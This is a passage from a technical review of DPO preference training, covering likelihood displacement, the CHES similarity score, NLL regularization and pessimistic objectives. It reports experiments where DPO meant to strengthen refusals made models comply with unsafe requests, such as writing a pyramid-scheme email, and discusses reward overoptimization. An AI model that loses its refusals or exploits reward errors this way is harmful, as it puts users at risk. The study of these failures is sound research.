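Razin and colleagues analyzed both forces together. They treated hidden vectors and output weights as free parameters, ignored the layers that compute the hidden vectors, and took the training steps to be infinitely small. For a single pair of one-token responses, write W⁺ and W⁻ for the two tokens' output weights. They proved that the chosen token's log-probability changes in proportion to

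m − (1 − p(y⁺ | x) + p(y⁻ | x)) · (W⁺·W⁻) − Σ p(z | x) · W_z·(W⁺ − W⁻)

where the sum runs over all other tokens z. The term m is never negative and grows with the lengths of the hidden vector and of the two tokens' output weights. The other two terms can pull the chosen token down. One does so when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar output weights, and the other when probable third tokens have weights that align with the difference W⁺ − W⁻. In the worked example, with output weights fixed, m contributes 0.9, the similarity of A and B takes away 1.0, and C takes away another 0.6. The total is −0.7, which gives −0.035 after multiplying by w.

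A companion theorem shows that another token z gains more probability the better its output weights align with W⁺ − W⁻. Output weights partly encode meaning, so if the two responses mean similar things, subtracting W⁻ from W⁺ removes much of what they share. The difference may then point towards something unrelated to the chosen token, or even opposed to it. In Razin and colleagues' main one-token experiments, the part of W⁺ − W⁻ perpendicular to W⁺ was longer than the part along it for every model and token pair.

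If the hidden vector stays fixed and only the output weights train, the chosen token's probability cannot fall. Razin and colleagues use this result to argue against an earlier explanation, the "squeezing effect", in which pushing down the rejected token sends its probability mainly to tokens that are already likely. That explanation came from an analysis of one-token responses with a fixed hidden vector, where the upward push on the chosen token always makes up for the squeezing.

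### Training No over Never

Razin and colleagues tested for the effect in real models, using the simplest setting they could find. Each prompt contained a statement and asked the model whether it would say such a thing, and the model answered with one token. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B for one epoch on suitable answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with β = 0.1. They did up to ten of these DPO runs for each pair of answers, each with a different prompt, and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

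| Model | Trained to prefer | Largest fall of the chosen token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No, but also yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
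| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

When the two answers were opposites, the probability lost by the chosen answer went to harmless variants of the same word, such as one with a different capital or a space in front, which count as separate tokens. When the answers were close in meaning, some of it went to the opposite answer, as expected from the theory. In a more realistic version of the same problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fewer unsafe requests after DPO training meant to make it refuse more.

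The table reports the largest fall between any two training steps, not the fall from start to finish, so the effect looks more lasting than it was. In most cases, the chosen token's probability first rose sharply and then fell, and after 100 steps it was still above its starting value, on average, in four of the six cases. Those four would not count as likelihood displacement under the paper's definition, which compares the model before and after training. The swing to the opposite answer could also be temporary. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer No over Never, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 on average by the fifth step, but by the 25th step nearly all the probability had gone to variants of No.

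The experiments are still strong evidence that the likelihood of chosen responses can fall without several of the causes earlier papers proposed, namely limited model capacity, many training pairs or output tokens, and the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. A model with 8 billion parameters has ample capacity for one prompt and one token. Razin and colleagues also repeated the experiments on base models without the fine-tuning, and the chosen token's probability still fell. Fine-tuning changed the size of the fall a lot, but not in a consistent direction. For OLMo-1B, with No preferred over Never, the fall was 0.13 without fine-tuning and 0.84 with it. For Gemma-2B, with Yes preferred over No, it was 0.58 without and 0.22 with.

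### The CHES score

Real responses have many tokens, and each position has its own hidden vector. Razin and colleagues showed that the chosen response's log-probability then also depends on inner products between hidden vectors, both across the two responses and within the chosen one. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. They found that over 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, and simplified by setting them all to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, then

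CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|²

This score has the same form as the gradient condition of Yuan and colleagues, but uses sums of hidden vectors instead of gradients. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the likelihood of chosen responses. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data, with no training.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES for each model and took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking: the bottom, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the top. They ran one epoch of DPO on each subset separately and measured how the log-probability of its chosen responses changed. The higher a subset's scores, the more this log-probability fell, with sharp falls in the high-scoring subsets and rises in the low-scoring ones. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar.

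They ran the same test on two other measures of similarity: edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden vectors. Neither predicted the fall in likelihood. In most of the subsets that these measures ranked as most similar, the likelihood of the chosen responses rose.

CHES may partly measure length. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one, and in low-scoring pairs it is often shorter. This happens because hidden vectors in current models nearly all have positive inner products with each other (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. The test did not compare CHES with a plain difference in length, so it is hard to tell how much of CHES's predictive power comes from similarity in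 the ordinary sense. A length effect is consistent with the theory, in which a longer rejected response does push the likelihood of the chosen response down more.

### Pairs that are almost the same

Edit distance had seemed a likely explanation for the fall, because it is easy to see how pairs that differ by only a few words can produce one. Suppose two responses are identical except for one word in the middle. Before that word, DPO's pushes on the shared tokens cancel exactly. At that word, DPO raises the probability of the chosen token and lowers that of the rejected one. After it, both responses contain the same tokens, and DPO pushes them up in the context of the chosen response and down in the slightly different context of the rejected one.

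Yuan and colleagues assumed in their analysis that each of these later tokens is somewhat more probable after the chosen word than after the rejected one. The downward push from the rejected response is then stronger than the upward push from the chosen one, because a token's log-probability responds more to its own logit when the token is less probable. So every shared token after the difference becomes a little less probable, and the longer the shared ending, the more the likelihood of the whole response falls. Meta suspected the same conflict in Llama 3's formatting tokens, but here it affects ordinary text.

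They tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the probability of the chosen response rose. It fell when both responses ended in "sentiment", and fell further when they ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the differing words pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

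Such pairs do occur in practice. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2025) gives two examples from UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen and rejected responses are both the single word "Female." In the other, the chosen response adds only that Dan, who got a coke out of the cooler, is the protagonist. In the paper's experiments with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the UltraFeedback test set, the chosen and rejected gradients had a positive inner product in 71.4% of pairs. The likelihood of the chosen response falls only if the inner product also exceeds |g⁺|², but the positive values show that the two pushes usually interfere. In 81.7% of pairs the inner product was smaller than |g⁻|², so a DPO step on one of these pairs would lower the likelihood of the rejected response as intended. The average log-probability of chosen responses also fell on the test set, so the effect isn't limited to the pairs that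 the model trains on.

The likely explanation for both these findings and the failure of edit distance to predict anything is that near-identical pairs do cause falls in likelihood, but are not the main cause in an ordinary dataset, where most pairs differ throughout. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also notes that the studies attributing the falls to similar pairs measured similarity in different ways, so they agree less than they seem to.

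### Comparisons that affect each other

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different condition for a response's probability to fall. A DPO step lowers it when the win rate implied by the model's current implicit rewards is higher than the true win rate, which is how often people or graders prefer the response to those it competes with. For example, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons becomes less probable if the model implies 75%. This is a sensible correction of the model's overconfidence, and it can happen to a response that is usually chosen.

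However, most preference datasets compare each response only once. A chosen response has then won all of its comparisons, while its implied win rate is always below 100%, so by this condition its likelihood should always rise. The condition assumes that a response's probability depends only on its own comparisons, much as in the model with separate logits. Kim and colleagues found that the likelihood of the chosen response rose after one DPO step on a single pair, but that the likelihood of many chosen responses fell after one step on a batch of pairs. They attribute this partly to responses being correlated in meaning, so that updating one affects others.

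Their result for a single pair is compatible with the one-token experiments, where a single prompt was enough to make the chosen token's probability fall. Those runs lasted 100 steps, and after five steps the probability was usually above its starting value there too.

Razin and colleagues explain, again for one-token responses, how training on other prompts' pairs can make a chosen token less likely. This can happen when another pair rejects the token, but also when the pair doesn't contain it. Suppose the present prompt's chosen answer is Yes, another prompt's pair prefers Sure to Maybe, and the model also finds Sure more likely than Maybe for the present prompt. If the hidden vectors of the two prompts have a positive inner product, training on the other pair raises Sure and lowers Maybe for the present prompt as well. Because Sure started with more probability, the combined probability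 of the two rises, so the other tokens, including Yes, lose probability. C lost probability for the same reason in the first row of the worked example. All the inner products were positive among the prompts that Razin and colleagues checked. This explanation fits earlier reports that larger datasets make the fall worse.

### Why the fall continues

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of individual chosen responses over four epochs. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on about 93,000 pairs from TL;DR using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.63% became less probable again in each of the next three.

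The likelihood of a chosen response can keep falling because DPO's weight w never changes sign, so the loss never pulls it back up, however low it goes. This weight shrinks as the margin grows, but only slowly at the β = 0.01 that Pipano and colleagues used. At a margin of 100, w is still about 54% of its starting value, whereas at β = 0.1 it would be almost zero. The share of chosen responses that keep falling also depends on the setting. When the team trained the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, 93.72% of the chosen responses that fell in the first epoch fell again in the second, but only 35.57% kept falling through the fourth.

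The KL penalty, which DPO keeps only in a weak sense, does not stop the drift either. Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO loss can also be derived from an optimization problem with a weaker penalty, which measures departure from the reference model only over the responses in the data. Each response contributes β · p₀ · t log t, where t is its probability divided by its reference probability p₀. This term is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at t = 1. When a response loses probability, other responses must gain it, and a true KL divergence includes their terms, while the weaker penalty leaves out any that are not in the data.

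If some response outside the data has a higher reward than those in it, the best solution to the weaker problem lowers every response in the data, including the chosen one, to at most 37% of its reference probability. This condition very likely holds when the data contain two responses per prompt. A response falls more the further its reward is below that of the best unseen response, and a smaller β magnifies the effect. A reward gap of 0.1 lowers the response's log-probability by 2 at β = 0.1 and by 11 at β = 0.01. This result describes the best solutions, not the path training takes. The DPO loss also has minima at which chosen responses keep or gain probability, and which one a model approaches depends on the shared parameters and the data.

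## First explanation: the term helps by stopping that fall

The usual case for the NLL term is an argument with four premises:

1. Under plain DPO, the likelihood of chosen responses falls.
2. This fall makes the model worse.
3. The NLL term prevents the fall.
4. Preventing the fall is what makes the model better.

Researchers often state this conclusion without the steps that support it. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which uses DPO with the NLL term as a baseline, describes the term as a way to limit the drop in the probability of rewarded answers. Pang and colleagues wrote only that the difference in likelihoods "may help explain" their better results. Their caution was reasonable, because each premise can fail while the others hold. For instance, a fall can be harmless, and a term that stops a harmful fall may still help mostly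 for other reasons.

### Where the likelihood does not fall

In Iterative RPO, the log-probability of chosen responses fell under plain DPO only on GSM8K. On ARC-Challenge and MATH, it barely rose under plain DPO and rose noticeably when the NLL term was added. The term also improved accuracy by about 2 points on ARC-Challenge and 5 on MATH. It can't have done so by stopping a fall in the average log-probability, because the average wasn't falling.

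On these two tests, the average probability of the chosen responses stayed nearly flat without the term and rose with it, and imitation would produce the same rise. Pang and colleagues published only average curves, though, so many chosen responses may have lost probability without the term while others gained, and the term may have stopped those losses.

There is also a setting in which a fall is close to inevitable and says little about quality. Suppose developers first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses until it reproduces their distribution, and then use it as the reference model p₀. Over new chosen responses, the average of log(p/p₀) is then

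−KL(p₀ ‖ p)

which is the negative of the KL divergence of p₀ from the trained model p. It is zero if p equals p₀ and negative otherwise. So any change to the model lowers the average log-probability of chosen responses, including a change that makes the model better than the responses it imitated. This fits the result on GSM8K, where the fall was largest for the model that had just learned to imitate the chosen responses. That model also got worse at mathematics during DPO, but the formula would predict a fall even if it had improved.

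### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Whether a fall does harm depends on where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues call the shift benign if probability moves from one polite refusal to another, and catastrophic if it moves to a response that complies with a dangerous request.

The likelihood of a particular response doesn't reliably show which of the two has happened. A model can word a refusal in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability, so any one of them can become a million times less likely while the model refuses as often as before. Users care about the total probability of all acceptable responses, which neither the DPO loss nor the NLL term measures.

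Razin and colleagues argue that in mathematics almost any displacement is catastrophic, because only a few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* gives the same reason for DPO's losses on mathematics and reasoning tests. The argument seems too strong, because a word problem has many correct solutions that differ in wording and in the order of steps, and probability can move among them harmlessly. On GSM8K, plain DPO raised accuracy by about 6 points while the likelihood of chosen responses fell, so either some of that fall was harmless or other effects of DPO outweighed it.

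### Training models to refuse

It is usually hard to tell whether the responses that gain probability are good or bad, so Razin and colleagues studied refusals, which are easy to classify. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. As prompts, they used 435 of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench.

Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one, though choosing at random gave similar results. Razin and colleagues then trained each model with DPO for one epoch on its own pairs from 85% of the prompts, with β = 0.1, and kept the other prompts for testing.

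On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. The training did nothing to reward helpfulness, so the trade-off between safety and helpfulness that is common in alignment can't be the cause. When asked for an email persuading retired women to join a pyramid scheme, Llama gave two refusals before training and wrote the email afterward.

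The pairs explain much of this. In more than 70% of them, both responses were refusals, so DPO was raising one refusal and lowering another, as when Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer No over Never. If Llama's candidate responses were refusals about 74% of the time, as in the evaluation before training, then fewer than one pair in ten can have set a refusal against a non-refusal, which was the contrast the developers wanted to teach. When Razin and colleagues trained the models only on pairs of two refusals, and separately only on pairs of two non-refusals, the chosen responses lost probability both times and the refusal rate dropped as it had with all the pairs.

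They compared three remedies. The first was to add an NLL term. The second was to train on different pairs, with responses from a variety of models, in which people had labeled one response a refusal and the other a non-refusal. The third was to keep only the 5% of the original pairs whose responses were least similar. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of chosen responses over the training sets.

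| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO + NLL term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO, least similar 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the NLL term |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the first explanation. Plain DPO made the chosen refusals much less likely and the models much less safe. Adding the NLL term reversed the drop in likelihood and prevented the loss of safety. The results on the human-labeled pairs also support this explanation, but Razin and colleagues used a learning rate five times lower for that run, so it is not a clean comparison.

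The NLL term had to be strong to achieve this. Razin and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. If their code sums the term over tokens, as their formula does, then at the start of training the term pushed up the likelihood of the chosen response twice as strongly as DPO did for Llama and twenty times as strongly for Gemma, so the Gemma run mostly trained the model to imitate the chosen responses.

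The chosen responses were the model's own, so imitating them could also only restore the original refusal rate and add a few percentage points at best. If fewer than one pair in ten was mixed, at most about 79% of Llama's chosen responses were refusals.

### Filtering out similar pairs

Razin and colleagues found the least similar pairs with a version of CHES, their score for how similar the model's hidden vectors are for two responses. This version compares average vectors instead of sums, so that length matters less. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs, so filtering mostly removed pairs from which the model could learn little about refusing. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more.

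Filtering gave higher refusal rates than the NLL term did, even though the chosen responses still became less likely. For Llama, their log-likelihood fell by 27.7, which makes a typical chosen response about 10¹² times less probable. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that the fall itself is harmful. The effect on refusals seems to have depended on where the probability went, and after filtering it presumably went to other refusals. When Razin and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO, a related method with a squared loss, filtering again improved refusal rates while the likelihood of chosen responses fell.

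Two details of the experiment weaken this conclusion somewhat. First, it is unclear whether the average fall of 27.7 covers all the original pairs or only those that survived the filter. If it covers all of them, it mostly describes responses that the filtered run never trained on. Second, the full set had about 370 pairs, or a dozen batches of 32, but the filtered 5% had only about 18, so one epoch was presumably a single step. Such short training could explain why refusals did not collapse, but not why they rose by more than with the NLL term. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would have separated the effect of filtering from that of shorter training, but Razin and colleagues do not report one.

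### How strong the term must be

Write g⁺ and g⁻ again for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, w for DPO's weight on the pair and a for the weight of the NLL term. A small training step on one pair changes the chosen log-probability, per unit of learning rate, by

(w + a) · |g⁺|² − w · g⁺·g⁻

Razin and colleagues prove the same relation for continuous training on a single pair. The NLL term contributes a · |g⁺|², which is never negative, so it always pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up. But it stops a fall only if

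a > w · (g⁺·g⁻ / |g⁺|² − 1)

In the three-response example from the previous section, the ratio g⁺·g⁻ / |g⁺|² was about 3.4, so the term needed a weight of 0.12.

This condition gets easier to meet as the margin grows and w shrinks. With the settings of Pang and colleagues and a 200-token response, the term at first prevents a fall only if the ratio is below 1.1. At a margin of 50, the ratio only has to be below about 8.5. An averaged term may therefore let the likelihood fall early and raise it again later. In a real dataset, other pairs also affect the likelihood of the same response, so these thresholds are rough.

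In most of the published runs, the term was strong enough to stop the likelihood of chosen responses from falling. With the term, that likelihood rose on GSM8K and in the refusal experiment. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, it stayed roughly flat, but the researchers did not test whether it would have fallen without the term. So the premise that the term prevents the fall holds if its coefficient is large enough for the data.

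### Chat quality peaks at a middling likelihood

Shi and colleagues asked whether it is worth keeping the likelihood of chosen responses high. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs that included multilingual conversation, code and safety. They used DPO, IPO and a method with a hinge loss, and tried six settings of the main hyperparameter for each.

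They measured quality by win probability, σ(r − r′), where r and r′ are a reward model's scores for the trained model's answer and a competitor's answer to the same prompt. The competitors included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. During training, they tracked both win probability and the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses in held-out pairs.

The relation between the two was curved. A quadratic curve fitted the results against GPT-3.5 Turbo with about 24% less error than a straight line for the smaller model, and 26% less for the larger one. An extra parameter always improves a fit, but usually by less than that. The best results came in the middle, not where the chosen responses were most likely and the rejected ones least likely, which is where the NLL term and DPO together push the model. Answer length doesn't explain the curve, since Shi and colleagues found no significant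 correlation between it and likelihood.

Part of the curve may reflect the course of training. Under DPO, the likelihood of chosen responses starts high and falls, while the model first improves and later overfits. Plotting quality against likelihood therefore produces a peak in the middle even if likelihood does not affect quality. The runs with an NLL term are a better test because they change the likelihood by other means.

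In those runs, the term barely affected quality where it barely affected the likelihood. When Shi and colleagues repeated the runs with the larger model on the private data, runs with similar likelihoods also tended to have similar win probabilities and similarly diverse answers throughout training. This partly supports the first explanation because it suggests the term affects quality through the likelihood. It also means that too large a coefficient could make the model worse.

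The researchers attribute the benefit of a somewhat lower likelihood to diversity. Models with a lower likelihood used a wider range of word sequences across their answers, which seemed to help them with unfamiliar prompts up to a point. To detect that point, the researchers tracked the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among those tokens.

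In a case with two tokens, if the token from the chosen response has a probability of 0.9 and the alternative has 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. As training lowers the chosen token's probability, the entropy rises to its maximum of 1 bit when both are at 0.5. If the chosen token's probability keeps falling, to 0.1, the entropy returns to 0.47 bits, but the alternative is now the more likely token. So a rise in entropy means that probability is spreading over more options, while a later drop suggests that it is concentrating on tokens people did not choose. With DPO and IPO, the entropy often began to fall at about the same time as the win probability, so this downturn comes close to measuring when displacement turns from benign to harmful.

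The second warning sign appeared with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising but the total probability of the top ten tokens shrank, so the model picked unlikely tokens more often. Shi and colleagues note that such a flat distribution can make a model switch languages mid-text. They suggest using both warning signs to stop training early, or adjusting the regularization strength during training instead of using a fixed NLL coefficient like Meta's for Llama 3.

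Shi and colleagues' evidence that a higher likelihood helps factual recall needs some care, because their main score favors short answers. When asked where Dakar is, a model with a high likelihood answered "Senegal" and got full marks, while one with a medium likelihood described its location correctly in a longer answer and got 8.7%. As a check, they had GPT-4o judge the answers to one of the two question sets instead. Scores went up, but the trend was similar, so style is probably not the whole explanation.

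In their 2026 paper on mismatched reference models, Yuan and colleagues also found that a small coefficient worked best for chat. Of the five values they tried between 0.01 and 0.5, 0.03 did best on AlpacaEval 2. They report that at 0.5 the term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, so the NLL must have been around 1.4. Their formula shows a sum over the response, but 1.4 is far too small for a sum and plausible as an average per token. If it is an average, a coefficient of 0.03 on a 200-token response is equivalent to a weight of only 0.00015 on the sum. A weight that small seems unlikely to stop the fall on pairs whose gradients conflict strongly.

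### Gains that preventing a fall cannot explain

If the term worked only by stopping damage, a model trained with it should do about as well as DPO would without the damage. That level is hard to observe, but *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives some indication. The researchers tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Plain DPO lowered the average score by 2.8 points from 64.9, while DPO with an SFT loss raised it by 3.9 points. The gain was largest on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning (6.4 points), and on ARC-Challenge (6.1 points).

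Their own method, N-DPO, averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds a regularization term meant to maintain probability mass. It still lost 1.0 point on average. N-DPO therefore undid most of DPO's damage, whereas adding an imitation loss improved the model well beyond its starting point. The extra gain seems to come more from learning from the chosen responses than from preserving their probability, but this evidence is only suggestive because N-DPO differs from DPO in more than one way.

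A steady likelihood also does not prevent all damage, as the losses on other tasks in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* show. The likelihood of the training responses is a weak indicator of how the model's answers change on quite different prompts.

Work on images gives similar results. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that the effect of varying the SFT coefficient depended on the task. The SFT loss made training more stable, but it could also cause overfitting on simple examples. The added stability is consistent with the first explanation, but it did not guarantee better performance.

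The table compares the settings in which researchers measured both the likelihood of chosen responses and the quality of the model.

| Setting | Chosen likelihood under plain DPO | Quality under plain DPO | Effect of the NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | Fell | Much worse | Likelihood rose, refusals recovered |
| GSM8K, from the chat model | Fell | Better | Likelihood rose, accuracy rose further |
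| GSM8K, after imitation | Fell more | Worse | Likelihood rose, accuracy rose |
| ARC-Challenge | Barely rose | Better | Likelihood rose, accuracy rose slightly |
| MATH | Barely rose | Unchanged | Likelihood rose, accuracy rose |
| Chat, Command R | Fell | Better, then worse | Best at a middling likelihood |

All four premises fit the refusal experiment, although filtering shows that the harm came from where the probability went and that behavior can improve while the likelihood falls. The premises also fit GSM8K after imitation, where likelihood and accuracy fell together and the term reversed both. On GSM8K without the imitation step, DPO helped despite the fall, so the premise that the fall does harm is weaker there. The fall may have limited the gain, but the results would look the same if the term had simply added imitation. The argument fails on ARC-Challenge and MATH because the likelihood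 did not fall. In chat, some fall seems to be part of how DPO improves the model, and a term that prevents it entirely would probably reduce quality.

The premise that preventing the fall produces the gain has the least support, because the NLL term both keeps the likelihood of chosen responses from dropping below its starting value and raises it further. None of these experiments separates the two effects. A loss that acts only when the likelihood is below its starting value, like the one in DPO-Positive, would come closer to testing the premise.

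## Second explanation: the term makes training pessimistic about untested responses

Most preference datasets contain two responses to each prompt, a tiny fraction of those a model could write. Liu and colleagues attribute the trouble with plain DPO to this limited coverage. In their account, the model comes to assign high implicit rewards to responses that nobody has compared, and because probabilities sum to one, the chosen responses become less likely. The NLL term helps, they argue, because adding it amounts to assuming the worst about responses on which the data provide little information.

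### Overoptimization as an effect of finite data

Suppose 1,000 responses are all worth exactly 0, and a reward model scores each of them with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest score will be about 3.2. A policy that always gives the top-scoring response appears to gain 3.2 but gains nothing. This can happen even when the average error is small, because optimization selects the largest errors. Errors also tend to be larger for responses unlike those in the data, so a policy optimized for high scores drifts towards responses whose scores are least reliable.

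*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) distinguishes overoptimization in DPO from overoptimization against a reward model, because DPO never scores newly generated responses and so cannot exploit a reward model's mistakes in the usual way. DPO can still overfit its training pairs and end up favoring responses unlike any in the data. But both problems come from fitting a reward to a finite set of comparisons. In DPO that reward is implicit, and the model is always the exact optimum for it, so any error in the reward is immediately an error in the model's behavior.

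The DPO loss does little to limit such errors. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider data in which every response appears in only one pair. The loss then approaches its minimum as the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero, as long as the chosen ones keep some fixed probability, however small. A model can therefore come close to minimizing the loss while putting nearly all its probability on responses that appear in no pair. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a solution but doesn't rule it out. Fisch and colleagues assume a separate parameter for every response, so their result describes which solutions the loss permits, and training may end up at a different one.

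### Coverage, and how DPO can fail without it

Coverage is how well the data represent the responses a policy would produce. One way to measure it is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the source of the data. If this ratio is at most 1,000, the average squared reward error on the policy's responses is at most 1,000 times the average on the data. Global coverage means that one such limit holds for every possible policy, while partial coverage means that it holds only for some, such as those close to the reference model or a single good policy one wants to match.

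Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can fail arbitrarily badly when coverage is only partial. They assume that the reference model generated the data and that DPO learned the reward well, with an average squared error of at most ε on the reference model's responses. A policy's score is its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. If global coverage fails, some policy meets the error bound and still scores minus infinity.

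The proof needs only three responses, the third of which the reference model never gives. Suppose the implicit rewards of the first two are both too low by √ε. Each then has e^(−√ε/β) times its probability in the best policy, and the missing probability must go to the third response. If √ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is almost 10% of the total. Because the reference model gives the third response probability zero, the KL divergence is infinite. The difference between the first two implicit rewards is still exactly right, so more comparisons between those two responses would never reveal the mistake.

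The infinity comes entirely from the KL penalty, since Song and colleagues assume that true rewards are bounded. It matters less than it may seem, because it requires a response that the reference model cannot produce, and a language model gives every response some probability. Global coverage therefore formally holds for a language model, but with an enormous ratio. Song and colleagues also proved that global coverage is enough for DPO to succeed, with a shortfall proportional to the ratio times √ε, but an enormous ratio makes that guarantee useless.

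Another of their constructions keeps all probabilities positive. A response has probability 1/n⁴ under the reference model, the implicit reward overestimates it by n, and all other implicit rewards are correct. The average squared error is then 1/n², which is very small when n is large. If n = 10 and every true reward is 0, the average squared error is 0.01, and the reference model gives the overrated response once in 10,000 times. The resulting policy gives it 69% of the time at β = 1 and practically always at β = 0.1.

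RLHF has more protection against this. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference model is at most 2R′/β. DPO's implicit reward has no such bound. When Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, estimated from the model's own samples, the divergence of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on TL;DR summaries fell from 69 to 49, and its win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. So some of DPO's trouble comes from a poorly enforced penalty. But this doesn't fully explain why methods that sample during training do better, because *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) still found a gap when both kinds of method used the same regularizer.

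Even a properly enforced KL penalty only measures distance from the reference model, regardless of which responses the data cover. The KL divergence can stay modest even when a rare response becomes exponentially more likely. Song and colleagues conjecture that the penalty is too weak to produce pessimism.

### Judging a policy by its least favorable reward

Pessimism means judging a policy by the least favorable reward function that still fits the data. A policy that relies on untested responses gets a low score, because some reward function that fits the data assigns them very low rewards. The score stays close to the policy's true value when the policy relies on well-compared responses, because the comparisons rule out reward functions that assign those responses much lower rewards than they deserve.

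*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this idea to comparisons. Its algorithm collects the reward functions that fit the data well and chooses the policy whose worst result under any of them is best. It measures each policy's result as its advantage over a fixed policy, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The search is computationally hard in general, but the paper notes that one could penalize reward functions for fitting poorly instead of requiring them to fit well. Liu and colleagues use such a penalty and get an objective that is easy to train.

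### From pessimism to the added term

Write E_p[r] for the average reward of the responses that p writes, L(r) for the average Bradley–Terry loss of the reward function r on the preference pairs, and q for the baseline policy. Liu and colleagues score a policy p by

min over r of { η · (E_p[r] − E_q[r] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)) + L(r) }

The minimizing reward function gives p a low reward relative to the baseline without fitting the comparisons too poorly, and the constant η sets the balance between the two. Lowering the reward of a response that often wins comparisons increases L(r), but lowering the reward of a response that is in no pair leaves L(r) unchanged. Training should find the policy with the highest score, which is a maximum over p of a minimum over r.

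**Exchange the two.** If the order doesn't matter, one can minimize over reward functions on the outside and maximize over policies on the inside:

min over r of { L(r) − η · E_q[r] + η · max over p of (E_p[r] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)) }

A classical minimax theorem allows this exchange when the objective is concave in the policy and behaves like a convex function of the reward. The first condition holds, but the second is an assumption about the available reward functions that a neural network may not satisfy. The KL penalty makes the best policy for each reward unique, which ensures that the policy found after the exchange also solves the original problem.

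In the new form, training fits a reward and penalizes the value that the best policy could achieve under that reward. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) uses the same penalty in its own variant of DPO and calls it a pessimistic regularizer.

**Solve the inner problem.** The maximum over p is the RLHF problem from the beginning of the report. Its solution is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), and its value is β log Z(x). This leaves, averaged over prompts,

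min over r of { L(r) + η · (β log Z(x) − E_q[r]) }

**Replace the reward by the policy.** As in DPO, r equals β log(p/p₀) + β log Z(x), where p is the best policy for r. Putting this into the bracket gives

β log Z(x) − E_q[β log(p/p₀)] − β log Z(x) = −β · E_q[log p] + β · E_q[log p₀]

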